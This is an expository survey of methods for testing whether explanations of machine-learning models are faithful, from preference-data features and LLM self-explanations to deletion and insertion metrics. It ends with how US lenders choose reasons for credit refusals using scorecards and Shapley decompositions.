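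The method has three steps. For each dataset, Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on the embedding differences, with about four features active for each pair. Language models then named the features and checked the names on other pairs. (The team calls the result of this check "fidelity", but it concerns the names of the features and not the prediction of choices.) Finally, a logistic regression estimated how each feature relates to the choice:

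P(A chosen) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γx),

where zⱼ is the value of feature j and x is the difference in word count. When the team left out x, features that resemble length emerged as preferences.

To measure how much the features predict together, Movva and colleagues fitted a regression to the sparse features and compared its AUC with those of two dense models. The first was a logistic regression on the full embedding difference, which has 1,536 numbers, and the second was a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B on the same kind of choices. They report the AUCs for five datasets, and the shares in the last two columns are calculated from these AUCs.

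| Dataset | AUC, sparse features | AUC, embeddings | AUC, reward model | Share of embeddings' signal | Share of reward model's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 94% | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 89% | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 59% | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 98% | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 80% | 65% |
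| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 84% | 67% |

On average, the 32 sparse features recover 84% of the signal available to the embeddings and 67% of the signal available to the reward model. That is a lot for so few features, but the results vary widely between datasets. For LMArena, a short list does almost as well as the reward model. For HH-RLHF, it recovers less than a third of the reward model's signal, and the embeddings themselves recover only about half, so much of the loss occurs before the embeddings are reduced to a short list. Part of the reason may be that the embeddings cover only the responses. Adding terms for how the prompt and response interact raised the embeddings' AUC for HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789.

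These figures also come from the features' numerical values, but a reader sees only the names. Since the names fit the values loosely, predictions from the names alone would probably be worse. The features can also carry information about length, so we would need the AUC of word count alone to know how much of the 0.672 reflects more than length.

Movva and colleagues also compared the features with the reasons people gave for their choices in Community Alignment. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that at least one of the four active features matched the person's explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The active features match much more often, but about a third of the explanations would have seemed to match a list unrelated to the pair.

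### Why a dataset isn't a model

The features in the table explain human choices, and three things change when the target is a model. The first is how accurate a predictor could be. People disagree with each other and with themselves, so no predictor of their choices could reach an AUC of 1, and it makes sense to compare the list with the best dense model available. A reward model always gives the same response the same score, so a sufficiently detailed surrogate could reproduce its scores perfectly. Any errors in the list's predictions are therefore due to something about the model that the list leaves out.

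Second, the table uses the reward model only as a benchmark for predicting human choices. Recovering 67% of its signal doesn't mean that the features reproduce 67% of its behaviour. Two predictors that each match the human choice in 70% of pairs may make their mistakes on entirely different pairs, and would then agree with each other only 40% of the time. To measure fidelity to the reward model, we would have to use its scores as the target, much as Wedgwood and colleagues used the choices of their three judges.

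The third difference is that we can run a model on any input, including edited ones, while a dataset contains only the choices people made. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices might learn to mark down sustainability only where it is irrelevant, or it might learn to mark it down everywhere. We could find out which by testing the trained model, but not from the dataset alone.

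Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature that predicts human choices even if the feature didn't cause them. In the LMArena data, visitors tended to vote against responses that refused toxic requests. A reward model trained on these votes chose the safe response in only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. The team then reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and retrained the model. Its score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in its other abilities. This is better evidence than any AUC that the refusal feature matters to the model, though it covers only one feature in one dataset.

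### Prediction by a reader

A person reading the list may make mistakes in applying the weights that a surrogate would not. Simulatability is how well a reader can predict a model's output using an explanation. Measuring it tests the explanation as people use it, and also works for prose explanations, which have no weights to put into a surrogate.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to the reasons language models give for their own answers. They gave 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. After each model answered and explained its answer, the test used a second, related question. They drew 7,000 such pairs of questions from seven datasets. In most of the datasets, the second question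 was based on a real record that differed from the first in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol.

The readers were five language models, four of which were also among the 18. Each saw the first question, the answer and the second question, and had to predict how the original model would answer the second. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues divided the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

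normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Explanations improved the readers' accuracy for all 18 models. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or from 11% to 36.5% after normalisation, so explanations removed at most about a third of the readers' errors. For Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.4%, a normalised gain of 28%.

To test how much of this gain comes from knowledge of the particular model, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The replacement serves the same purpose as the random list, but it is a much tougher baseline because it is a sensible explanation of the same answer. The normalised gain fell in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the Gemma 3 models from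 35.0% to 33.2%.

Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Some of this benefit may come from accurate information that applies to both models because they weigh the evidence in similar ways, and some from a more general effect on the readers. Without explanations, readers wrongly predicted a change in 17–39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, depending on the reader. Explanations reduced this to 12–20%. An explanation could produce part of this reduction merely by making the first answer seem well founded.

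The average gain also includes explanations that made predictions worse. For between 5.8% and 15.1% of questions, depending on the model, all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing the explanation, though some of them may have been wrong without it too. The worst results came from moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit, where the average normalised gain was only 6%. Explanations by Gemma 3 12B made predictions worse there, with a normalised gain of −30%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

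Inconsistent answers account for only a small part of the readers' errors. For Qwen3-32B, a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a normalised gain of 77.8%, but the team measured 35.6%. The gain for this model shrank as the second question differed more from the first. Readers that predicted better without explanations gained less from them. The two strongest improved by about 5 percentage points and the other three by 11 or 12. All these readers were language models, and the main test covers only yes-or-no questions about tabular records. The test shows that self-explanations contain usable information. It does not show that a person would benefit equally, or that explanations of long free-form answers also contain usable information.

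### How long a list can be

For *Overlooked Factors*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested concept lists on 125 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Three groups got lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw ten example photographs for each of four types of scene instead. Participants with a list looked at a photograph and marked which of the listed concepts it showed. The list gave each concept a weight for each type of scene, and the screen displayed the resulting totals. The researchers counted the scene with the highest total as the participant's prediction of the network's output.

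| Explanation | Concepts recognised, of those present | Correct predictions | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The study used only photographs for which the list, with correct labels, gives the same answer as the network. Someone who recognised every concept correctly would therefore have predicted every answer correctly, so the whole shortfall comes from misjudged concepts. On photographs in general, the surrogate's own errors would add to the shortfall. Misjudged concepts can reduce accuracy even with the best list. In the invented model, a reader who misjudges length in a random 10% of cases predicts 89.6% of the decisions, no better than looking only for citations.

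Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts. When participants chose between lists of different lengths after seeing how often each agreed with the network, 28% preferred 8 concepts, 33% preferred 16, 21% preferred 32 and only 6% preferred 64. The longer lists also took participants up to 2.7 times as long, with about the same accuracy for all three lengths tested. But the study doesn't show that prediction becomes much less accurate at 32 concepts, and accuracy varied so much between participants (standard deviations of 22 to 27 percentage points) that small differences mean little.

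Choosing only photographs on which the list and the network agree also removed the main advantage of a longer list, which is that it can agree with the network more often. The size of this advantage depends on the model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, going from 32 to 128 features didn't raise the AUC, so a list four times as long would have taken more effort to read without improving the predictions. In the invented model, the second and third concepts determine the output in rare cases, but adding them raises R² only from 0.92 to 0.93, so the average score alone would give little reason to include them.

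Making each concept easier to use can also reduce fidelity. In *UFO*, surrogates that treated each concept as present or absent matched the scene network's outputs less closely than surrogates that used continuous values. With 32 concepts and the 20 most common scenes, the average distance from the network's outputs was 4.12 for the present-or-absent surrogates and 2.20 for the continuous ones. Readers may still find the present-or-absent surrogates more useful, because yes-or-no concepts are easier for them.

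The number of concepts a reader has to consider at once probably matters more than the total. Only about four of Movva and colleagues' 32 features are active for a given pair of responses. A person would have to check all 32 to find those four, but a tool could find them and show the reader a short local list drawn from the longer global one. Mayne and colleagues' results also favour selection over completeness. For the Qwen 3 models, readers predicted better from the explanations written for users (135 words on average) than from the models' full reasoning (722 words), perhaps because the models had been prompted to name what mattered.

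## Does the model depend on the concepts named?

An intervention can show whether a model uses citations or something that tends to come with them, which a fidelity score can't. The surrogate fitted on citations alone, ŝ = 0.17 + 1.6C, predicts that adding a citation raises the invented model's score by 1.6. When we add one and keep the length the same, the score doesn't change. When we make a short response long without changing its citations, the score rises by 2, as a surrogate fitted on length predicts. Unedited responses could show the same thing, but only if someone had recorded their length.

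### Removing, keeping and predicting

Three standard measures turn such edits into numbers. Shanklin and colleagues trace two of them to DeYoung and others, who designed them for explanations that pick out words in a text. Let s(x) be the model's score for an input x, with the sign chosen so that a higher value means more support for the output we want to explain. If R is the set of concepts in the explanation, then

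comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept).

Comprehensiveness is high when the output depends on the named concepts. Sufficiency is low when the named concepts support the output almost as well as the whole input, so a lower sufficiency score is better.

Infidelity, which comes from Yeh and others, applies to explanations that give each concept a weight. The tester chooses a distribution of changes I to the input, and compares the drop in score that the weights φ predict with the drop that occurs:

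infidelity = average over I of (φᵀI − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

If each change removes some yes-or-no concepts, φᵀI is the sum of the weights of the removed concepts. An infidelity of 0 means that the weights exactly predict every drop in the model's output.

A long response that cites a source, is in standard English and isn't on a medical topic has a score of 2. A tester shortens it half the time and removes the citation the other half. The citation surrogate predicts drops of 0 and 1.6, but the actual drops are 2 and 0, so its infidelity is (2² + 1.6²)/2 = 3.28. The length surrogate predicts both drops correctly, so its infidelity is 0.

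The table shows the other two measures for this response and for a second one, which is long, has no citation, is in non-standard English and is on a medical topic. The model rejects the second response with a score of −1, so we reverse the sign of the score to explain the rejection. We remove a concept by setting it to 0.

| Decision | Concepts named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
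|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Length | 2 | 0 |
| Acceptance | Citations | 0 | 2 |
| Rejection | Non-standard English | 3 | 1 |
| Rejection | Non-standard English and medical topic | 3 | −2 |

For the acceptance, length scores well on both measures and citations score badly. For the rejection, removing either concept cancels the whole penalty of 3, so naming only non-standard English gives the same comprehensiveness as naming both. But naming it alone gives a sufficiency of 1, no better than an empty list. The rejection therefore depends on the non-standard English, even though that concept brings no penalty by itself.

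Sufficiency also depends on the values we give the concepts we don't keep. Setting them all to 0 makes the response short, and the model rejects short responses anyway, so even an empty list of concepts reproduces the rejection. If we keep the response long, naming non-standard English alone no longer reproduces the rejection, but naming both concepts does.

Infidelity similarly depends on which changes the tester makes. If the tester removes non-standard English and medical topic only one at a time, weights of 3 each predict every drop perfectly. If the tester removes both together in a third of cases, the same weights predict a drop of 6 in those cases, but the actual drop is 3. The best weights are then 2 each, which still give an infidelity of 1.

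### Rewriting the text

In the invented model, we change a concept by replacing a 1 with a 0. For a real text, someone has to write a counterfactual, which is a version of the text where one concept differs and the rest stays the same. In a restaurant review, they might turn praise for the food into a complaint and leave the remarks about the service alone. The difference between the model's outputs on the two versions estimates the effect of the concept. We can then compare this estimate with the effect stated in an explanation.

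*CEBaB* (2022) is a benchmark that measures the effects of real-world concepts on language-processing models. According to *LIBERTy* (2026), a newer benchmark, *CEBaB* showed that many popular explanation methods estimate these effects inaccurately and often do no better than a naive matching baseline. Matching finds an existing text that differs from the original in the concept of interest but has the same other concepts, then compares the model's outputs on the two texts. It doesn't analyse how the model works, so a more elaborate method that performs no better adds little.

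*Walk the Talk?* (2025) examines the explanations that language models give for their own answers. Its method identifies the concepts in a question that most affect the model's answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions them. If a patient's age affects a medical answer more than anything else does, but the explanation mentions only symptoms, the method shows that the explanation is unfaithful and that age is missing from it. A single score, such as the normalised gain that Mayne and colleagues calculated, doesn't identify the missing concept. *Walk the Talk?* reports patterns of unfaithfulness in three language models on two sets of questions, and warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make users overconfident.

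A rewrite can change more than the concept of interest. Suppose we ask a language model to add a source to short responses, and the extra sentence makes half of them long. The invented model's average score for these responses rises by 1, and the citations seem to be the cause. We can check this by adding the same amount of text without a citation. This also raises the average by 1, so the citation itself has no effect. Hou and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by editing reference lists, but few concepts are confined to one part of the input as references are.

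Whether the rise of 1 is a mistake depends on whether we want the direct or the indirect effect of citations. The direct effect, with length held fixed, is 0. But if citing a source normally takes an extra sentence, a writer who adds citations will also write more and so get higher scores on average, which is an indirect effect. *LIBERTy* cites a recent call for benchmarks that cover both effects. It uses structural counterfactuals, in which a change to one concept also changes whatever depends on that concept, according to an explicit causal model. Anyone who claims that a model depends on citations should say which effect they mean.

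### Editing the model's internal state

Testers can also change a concept by editing the numbers that a network computes partway through. Suppose these numbers form a list h, and a concept corresponds to a direction v, so that vᵀh measures how strongly the concept is present. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, derive the smallest edit that removes the concept:

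h′ = h − (vᵀh / vᵀv)v.

The tester subtracts the part of h that lies along v, runs the rest of the network on the result, h′, and measures how much the output changes. Nobody has to rewrite any text, and the same edit works on thousands of inputs.

The edit removes exactly the direction v, but v may not match the concept. Suppose the invented model stores length and citations as two numbers, h = (L, C), and uses only the first. An analyst who doesn't know this might estimate the citation direction by subtracting the average h of responses without a citation from the average h of responses with one. Since 90% of responses with a citation are long, compared with only 10% of those without, this gives v = (0.8, 1). A long response with a citation has h = (1, 1), and removing v leaves about (0.12, −0.10). If W and T aren't both true, the score falls from 2 to 0.24 and the model rejects the response.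 The edit has removed most of the length value, so the test wrongly suggests that the model depends on citations.

*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) edits concepts inside networks that classify images. Like some earlier methods, it finds concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation. This approximates the matrix of internal numbers A, which has one row per input, by a product UWᵀ, where U and W have no negative entries. Each column of W is a concept's direction, and the matching column of U records how much of that concept each input has.

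Earlier methods chose U and W only to reproduce A as closely as possible. Bhusal and colleagues point out that even a small error in A can change the network's predictions. They took photographs that a network had classified correctly and rebuilt the internal numbers with CRAFT, one of the earlier methods. For the category "train", the network then classified only 40% correctly. FACE therefore minimises

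½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(g(A) ‖ g(UWᵀ)),

where g gives the probabilities that the rest of the network predicts, and KL measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. The analyst chooses λ, which sets how much the predictions count.

Bhusal and colleagues test the result with concept deletion and concept insertion. For deletion, they remove the concepts one by one, starting with the most important, and record how steeply the network's accuracy falls. For insertion, they start from a blank representation and measure how quickly accuracy recovers as they add the important concepts back. Deletion resembles comprehensiveness and insertion resembles sufficiency, except that higher scores are better for both. On photographs from ten ImageNet categories, FACE scored 0.891 for deletion and CRAFT scored 0.752. Their insertion scores were closer, at 0.969 and 0.932.

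On CelebA, a set of face photographs, FACE scored 0.971 for insertion but only 0.635 for deletion. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that with only four categories, a few concepts are enough to restore the prediction, while removing them may not fully disrupt it. Similarly, if a model accepts any response with a citation or more than 500 words, adding a citation is enough to get a response accepted, but removing it from a response that stays over 500 words doesn't change the result.

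FACE's concepts don't come with names, so a person has to look at examples and decide what each one represents. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) starts from the names instead, using a method called language-anchored decomposition. For each category, a language model proposes 25 concepts, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase, then estimates how strongly each part of a photograph shows each concept. The method uses these estimates in place of U and fits only the directions W, without changing the network it explains.

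They compared their method with FACE, CRAFT and Invertible Concept-based Explanations, which also uses matrix factorisation. The tests covered 500 ImageNet categories and 364 kinds of scene from Places365.

| Method | ImageNet, insertion | ImageNet, deletion | Places365, insertion | Places365, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-anchored decomposition | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
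| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| Invertible Concept-based Explanations | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

On both collections, language-anchored decomposition is better than FACE at insertion and worse at deletion. Akash and colleagues attribute this to the fact that FACE can use any direction that affects the decision, even one that nobody could interpret, while their own method can use only named concepts. This restriction doesn't always lower the deletion score. On photographs of diseased retinas, their method scored 0.954 and FACE 0.863, perhaps because signs of disease occupy small, distinct areas that match the named concepts well.

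Akash and colleagues also tried learning the amounts U from the data instead of fixing them with CLIP. In both versions, the network's predictions on the rebuilt numbers agreed almost perfectly with its original predictions (1.000 to three decimal places). But the deletion score was 0.902 with fixed amounts and only 0.507 with learned ones. Here too, a fidelity measure did not reflect a large difference between two explanations.

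None of these scores measures whether the concept names are right. Deleting the direction labelled "maple neck" can show that the network depends on it, but the evidence for the label comes mainly from CLIP and from where the concept appears in photographs.

The scores also rise with the number of concepts. For ImageNet, Akash and colleagues report:

| Concepts per category | Insertion | Deletion |
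|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.941 | 0.860 |
| 25 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.953 |
| 100 | 0.992 | 0.956 |

Their method's deletion score with 50 concepts is higher than FACE's with 25, so which method scores higher can depend on the length of the list. Bhusal and colleagues also found that longer lists score higher, though scores rose little beyond 25 concepts.

Longer lists have an advantage in tests like these. If an explanation lists everything in the input, keeping only the listed concepts leaves the input unchanged, so its sufficiency is a perfect 0 whatever the model does. Comparisons are therefore fair only between lists of the same length. A list of 8 or 16 concepts, the length most of Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants wanted, will usually score worse than a list of 100.

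### Random explanations and methods of removal

Removing anything from an input can change the model's output, partly because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data. A large drop in the score may therefore reflect damage to the input more than the importance of what was removed. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) addresses this by comparing each explanation with 50 random ones of the same size. Its explanations highlight words and word fragments rather than concepts, but the same problem affects any test that removes part of an input.

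Their main measure is a form of sufficiency. They keep the 20% of the text that an explanation ranks highest, and calculate how much of the model's support for its answer remains:

retention = (s(kept words) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text)).

The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats. An explanation no better than chance has a win rate of about 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty count anything above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness.

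They also vary what happens to the other words. One method deletes them and the other replaces them with words from unrelated examples, which keeps the text at its original length. In their illustration, a model classifies "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" as positive, and the explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the same model and explanation, retention is 0.79 and the win rate is 92% when the other words are deleted, but 0.39 and 68% when they are replaced.

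Basu and Chakraborty applied both methods to seven language models and four English classification tasks. Some explanations used attention, which reflects how much weight the model gives each word when it combines information. Others used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's representation. For attention-based explanations, switching the removal method moved the win rate across the 55% line in 5 of the 28 model-task pairs. The largest gap, 44 percentage points, occurred with Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Qwen 2.5 had win rates of 77.3% and 77.5% on the same task.

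Neither method is consistently stricter. Deletion tended to give higher win rates on short texts, but the pattern reversed for most models on long film reviews. On those reviews, for instance, Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty think deleting most of a long review leaves badly degraded text. In a smaller test with GPT-2, replacing words with a marker for unknown words gave a win rate of 12.9%, and deletion gave 59.8%. A tester who used only the markers would have concluded that the explanations were much worse than random.

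Explanations did worse than random ones in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method tested with deletion. Most of these 18 used gradients, which often highlighted function words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. In 16 of the 18, the win rate was between 40% and 50%, so most of these explanations were close to uninformative rather than strongly misleading.

Raw comprehensiveness scores can also be misleading without a comparison with random explanations. Basu and Chakraborty evaluated the written reasoning of ten models both ways in 120 tests, removing or keeping whole steps instead of words. The two methods disagreed about comprehensiveness in 53 cases, and in 49 of these the raw score was favourable while the comparison with random steps wasn't. In one test on Llama 70B, raw comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate against random steps was only 19%. Removing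 almost any step would have produced a large drop, so the high score wasn't evidence that the explanation included the important ones.

Another remedy for unnatural inputs is to train the model further on inputs with missing parts, as F-Fidelity does. Basu and Chakraborty object that the test then describes the retrained model, not the one in use. They recommend testing with at least two removal methods and treating the gap between the results as uncertainty about the explanation. In four of the cases they examined where the right verdict seemed clear, the explanation highlighted words like "a" but not the adjectives, and both methods gave it a win rate of 0%. This supports the recommendation, though four extreme cases can't show that agreement between methods is reliable in closer ones.

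### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Even with perfect measurements, standard tests can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues describe a test of faithfulness as a combination of three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response by the model, and how to combine the results. They write this as

faithfulness of explanation e = 𝒜 over ω ∼ ν of [ℓ(ω; s)].

Here ν determines the comparisons ω, ℓ gives each comparison a mark based on the model's scores, and 𝒜 combines the marks, usually by averaging. The paper expresses eight existing measures in this form, including the three defined above.

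| Measure | Comparisons | Good response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named concepts | The score falls a lot | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the named concepts | The score stays high | Single comparison |
| Infidelity | Inputs with various changes | The weights predict the change in score | Average |

Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four yes-or-no features, which we can treat as concepts, to show that these choices matter. All four concepts are true of the input, and the model gives it a score of 20. Removing one concept lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the concept. Each of three explanations gives weights to all four concepts. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each names only the two concepts with the largest weights.

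| Explanation | Weights | Concepts named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation best. A's weights match the effect of removing each concept on its own, so its infidelity is 0. But the score is only 1 when concepts 1 and 2 are present without the other two, so A has the worst sufficiency. C has the best comprehensiveness because removing concepts 3 and 4 together lowers the score from 20 to 1, even though removing either one alone hardly changes it.

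Any two of the three measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. Among explanations A, B and C, infidelity ranks A highest, sufficiency ranks B highest, and comprehensiveness ranks C highest. The three measures can't all disagree about a single pair, since a pair has only two possible orders. The model in the example isn't especially strange. Adding a concept never lowers its score, though the concepts have strong joint effects.

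Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of such disagreement. People might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. They might agree on what to measure but use instruments with different errors. Or they might agree that an explanation should be true of the model but fill in the details differently. Shanklin and colleagues think the third best fits the measures they examined. Before running a test, someone has to decide what claim the list of concepts expresses, and they think this decision must be based on the explanation's intended use. Relevant considerations include the form of the explanation, any rules about what it must disclose, and the purpose of disclosing it. Sun similarly concludes that no single measure is enough for every task and application.

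Other researchers draw harsher conclusions from the disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and others, who concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also quote Azzolin and others, who doubt that faithfulness is a sensible design goal, at least for graph neural networks, which process data about linked items.

Researchers can test whether a measure is unreliable in the usual sense. Li and colleagues calculated measures repeatedly on the same concepts and compared results across different parts of the data. They rejected four measures because the results weren't consistent enough. Only one of these was among their seven measures of faithfulness, and the other three measured how readable a concept is. So some measures are unreliable, but two measures can also each give consistent results and still disagree with each other.

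The four-concept example supports Shanklin and colleagues because its numbers are exact, so more careful measurement wouldn't make the rankings agree. Basu and Chakraborty's 44-point gap is harder to classify. It looks like measurement error, since both removal methods test whether the highlighted words are enough to support the answer. But the methods could also be testing different claims, because being enough when the other words are missing may not be the same as being enough when they are irrelevant. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the claim or the measurement, and say that it may depend on the setting.

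Knowing who will use the explanation makes it easier to choose a test for the invented model. A writer deciding whether to add citations needs a test of dependence. Someone who wants to know whether length alone gets a response accepted needs a test of sufficiency that varies the other concepts, because setting them all to 0 would miss the medical responses in non-standard English. Someone who wants to predict the scores of responses they plan to edit needs an explanation with low infidelity for those edits.

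Letting the use decide also creates a risk that developers will describe it in whatever way favours their explanation. Shanklin and colleagues want developers to publish the details of their test and the reasons for each choice, so that others can dispute them. They apply this approach to the notices that lenders send to refused applicants, where the setting justifies some choices and leaves others open.

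## How lenders choose the reasons for a refusal

Amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 first required US lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, or to tell them that they can request those reasons. Regulation B, a federal rule, sets out the details. Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes for this requirement. Lawmakers thought that lenders who had to explain their refusals would be less likely to discriminate. The notice should also help applicants learn where they fell short, so that they can improve their record or correct an error in it.

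### What the law requires

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official interpretation of it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires lenders to give accurate reasons. A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scores, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must name the real factor, such as the age of a car in the CFPB's example, even if the applicant may not see how that factor relates to creditworthiness.

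These are requirements of faithfulness, and a factor that merely predicts refusals doesn't meet them. If a lender's model worked like the invented one, "no source cited" would be an improper reason.

Reasons also have to be specific. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards, according to Regulation B as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. But it needn't describe how or why a factor counted against them. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

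The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB comments that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. This advice can conflict with the rule against leaving out a principal reason. If six factors contribute about equally to a refusal, a notice with four reasons omits two that matter as much as those it lists. The comments give no threshold for how much a factor must contribute to count as principal.

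Reasons that accurately describe the model can also be the wrong ones for the notice. If an application passes the scoring model and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses it, the reasons must come from both stages. If the lender refuses automatically because of one fact, such as a bankruptcy, it must name that fact.

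As Shanklin and colleagues recount, a 2022 CFPB circular clarified that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. *Circular 2023-03* added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if the reasons listed don't specifically and accurately indicate the lender's principal reasons. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. Its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives general grounds, such as reducing compliance burdens, and identifies no fault in either circular. It describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

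The notice duty still stands because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, and a 2026 change to the regulation's rules on disparate impact left it in place. But the CFPB announced that it would not prioritise enforcement action against lenders that depart from the withdrawn guidance.

### Points lost on a scorecard

Lenders have long used scorecards, which award points for each factor and add them up. The official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a scorecard. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average, which can be the average for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to either one.

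The table shows an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 200. The applicant has 150 points.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 48 | 8 | 75 | 35 |
| Card utilisation | 25 | 50 | 25 | 54 | 29 |
| Length of credit history | 24 | 42 | 18 | 45 | 21 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 36 | 40 | 4 | 44 | 8 |
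| Time at address | 25 | 22 | −3 | 24 | −1 |
| Total | 150 | 202 | 52 | 242 | 92 |

When the applicant is compared with those who just passed, card utilisation (the share of available credit in use) leads the list, followed by length of credit history. When the comparison is with all applicants, payment history leads, followed by utilisation. Most applicants in this example have good payment records, but those who barely pass often don't, so a poor record counts little against the applicant in the first comparison and a lot in the second. The factors listed in a notice with two reasons would depend on the method, but a notice with four would list the same factors either way. The official interpretation accepts both methods.

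The points are added together, so the shortfalls sum to the whole gap. Raising one factor to the reference average adds exactly that factor's shortfall to the score, whatever the applicant's other points are. With an additive model and a fixed reference, the list with the largest shortfalls scores best on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, so the disagreement that Shanklin and colleagues constructed for their four-concept model can't arise.

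Even here, acting on the reasons would not necessarily lead to approval. If the applicant matched the average for applicants who just passed on both utilisation and length of credit history, the total would be 193, still 7 points too low.

### Baseline Shapley

When factors interact, the number of points an applicant loses on one factor depends on the others. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) propose a method for this case in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. They consider a model that estimates an applicant's probability of default, where the lender refuses the applicant if that probability is above a chosen threshold. The method explains f, the log-odds of default.

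The lender first groups related features into factors that it can name to an applicant. It then chooses a reference profile that the model would approve and divides the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference among the factors. It gives the factors with the largest shares as the reasons for the refusal.

To calculate the shares, the lender starts from the reference profile and switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much f changes at each switch. The change can depend on which factors have already switched. Baseline Shapley therefore averages each factor's change over all possible orders. With m factors, the share of factor k is

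Eₖ = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [f(S and k) − f(S)].

S stands for each group of the other factors in turn, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of factors in it. f(S) is the model's output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S switch before k. The shares always add up to the whole difference. The calculation needs 2ᵐ runs of the model, which Nair and colleagues consider manageable for up to about 20 factors.

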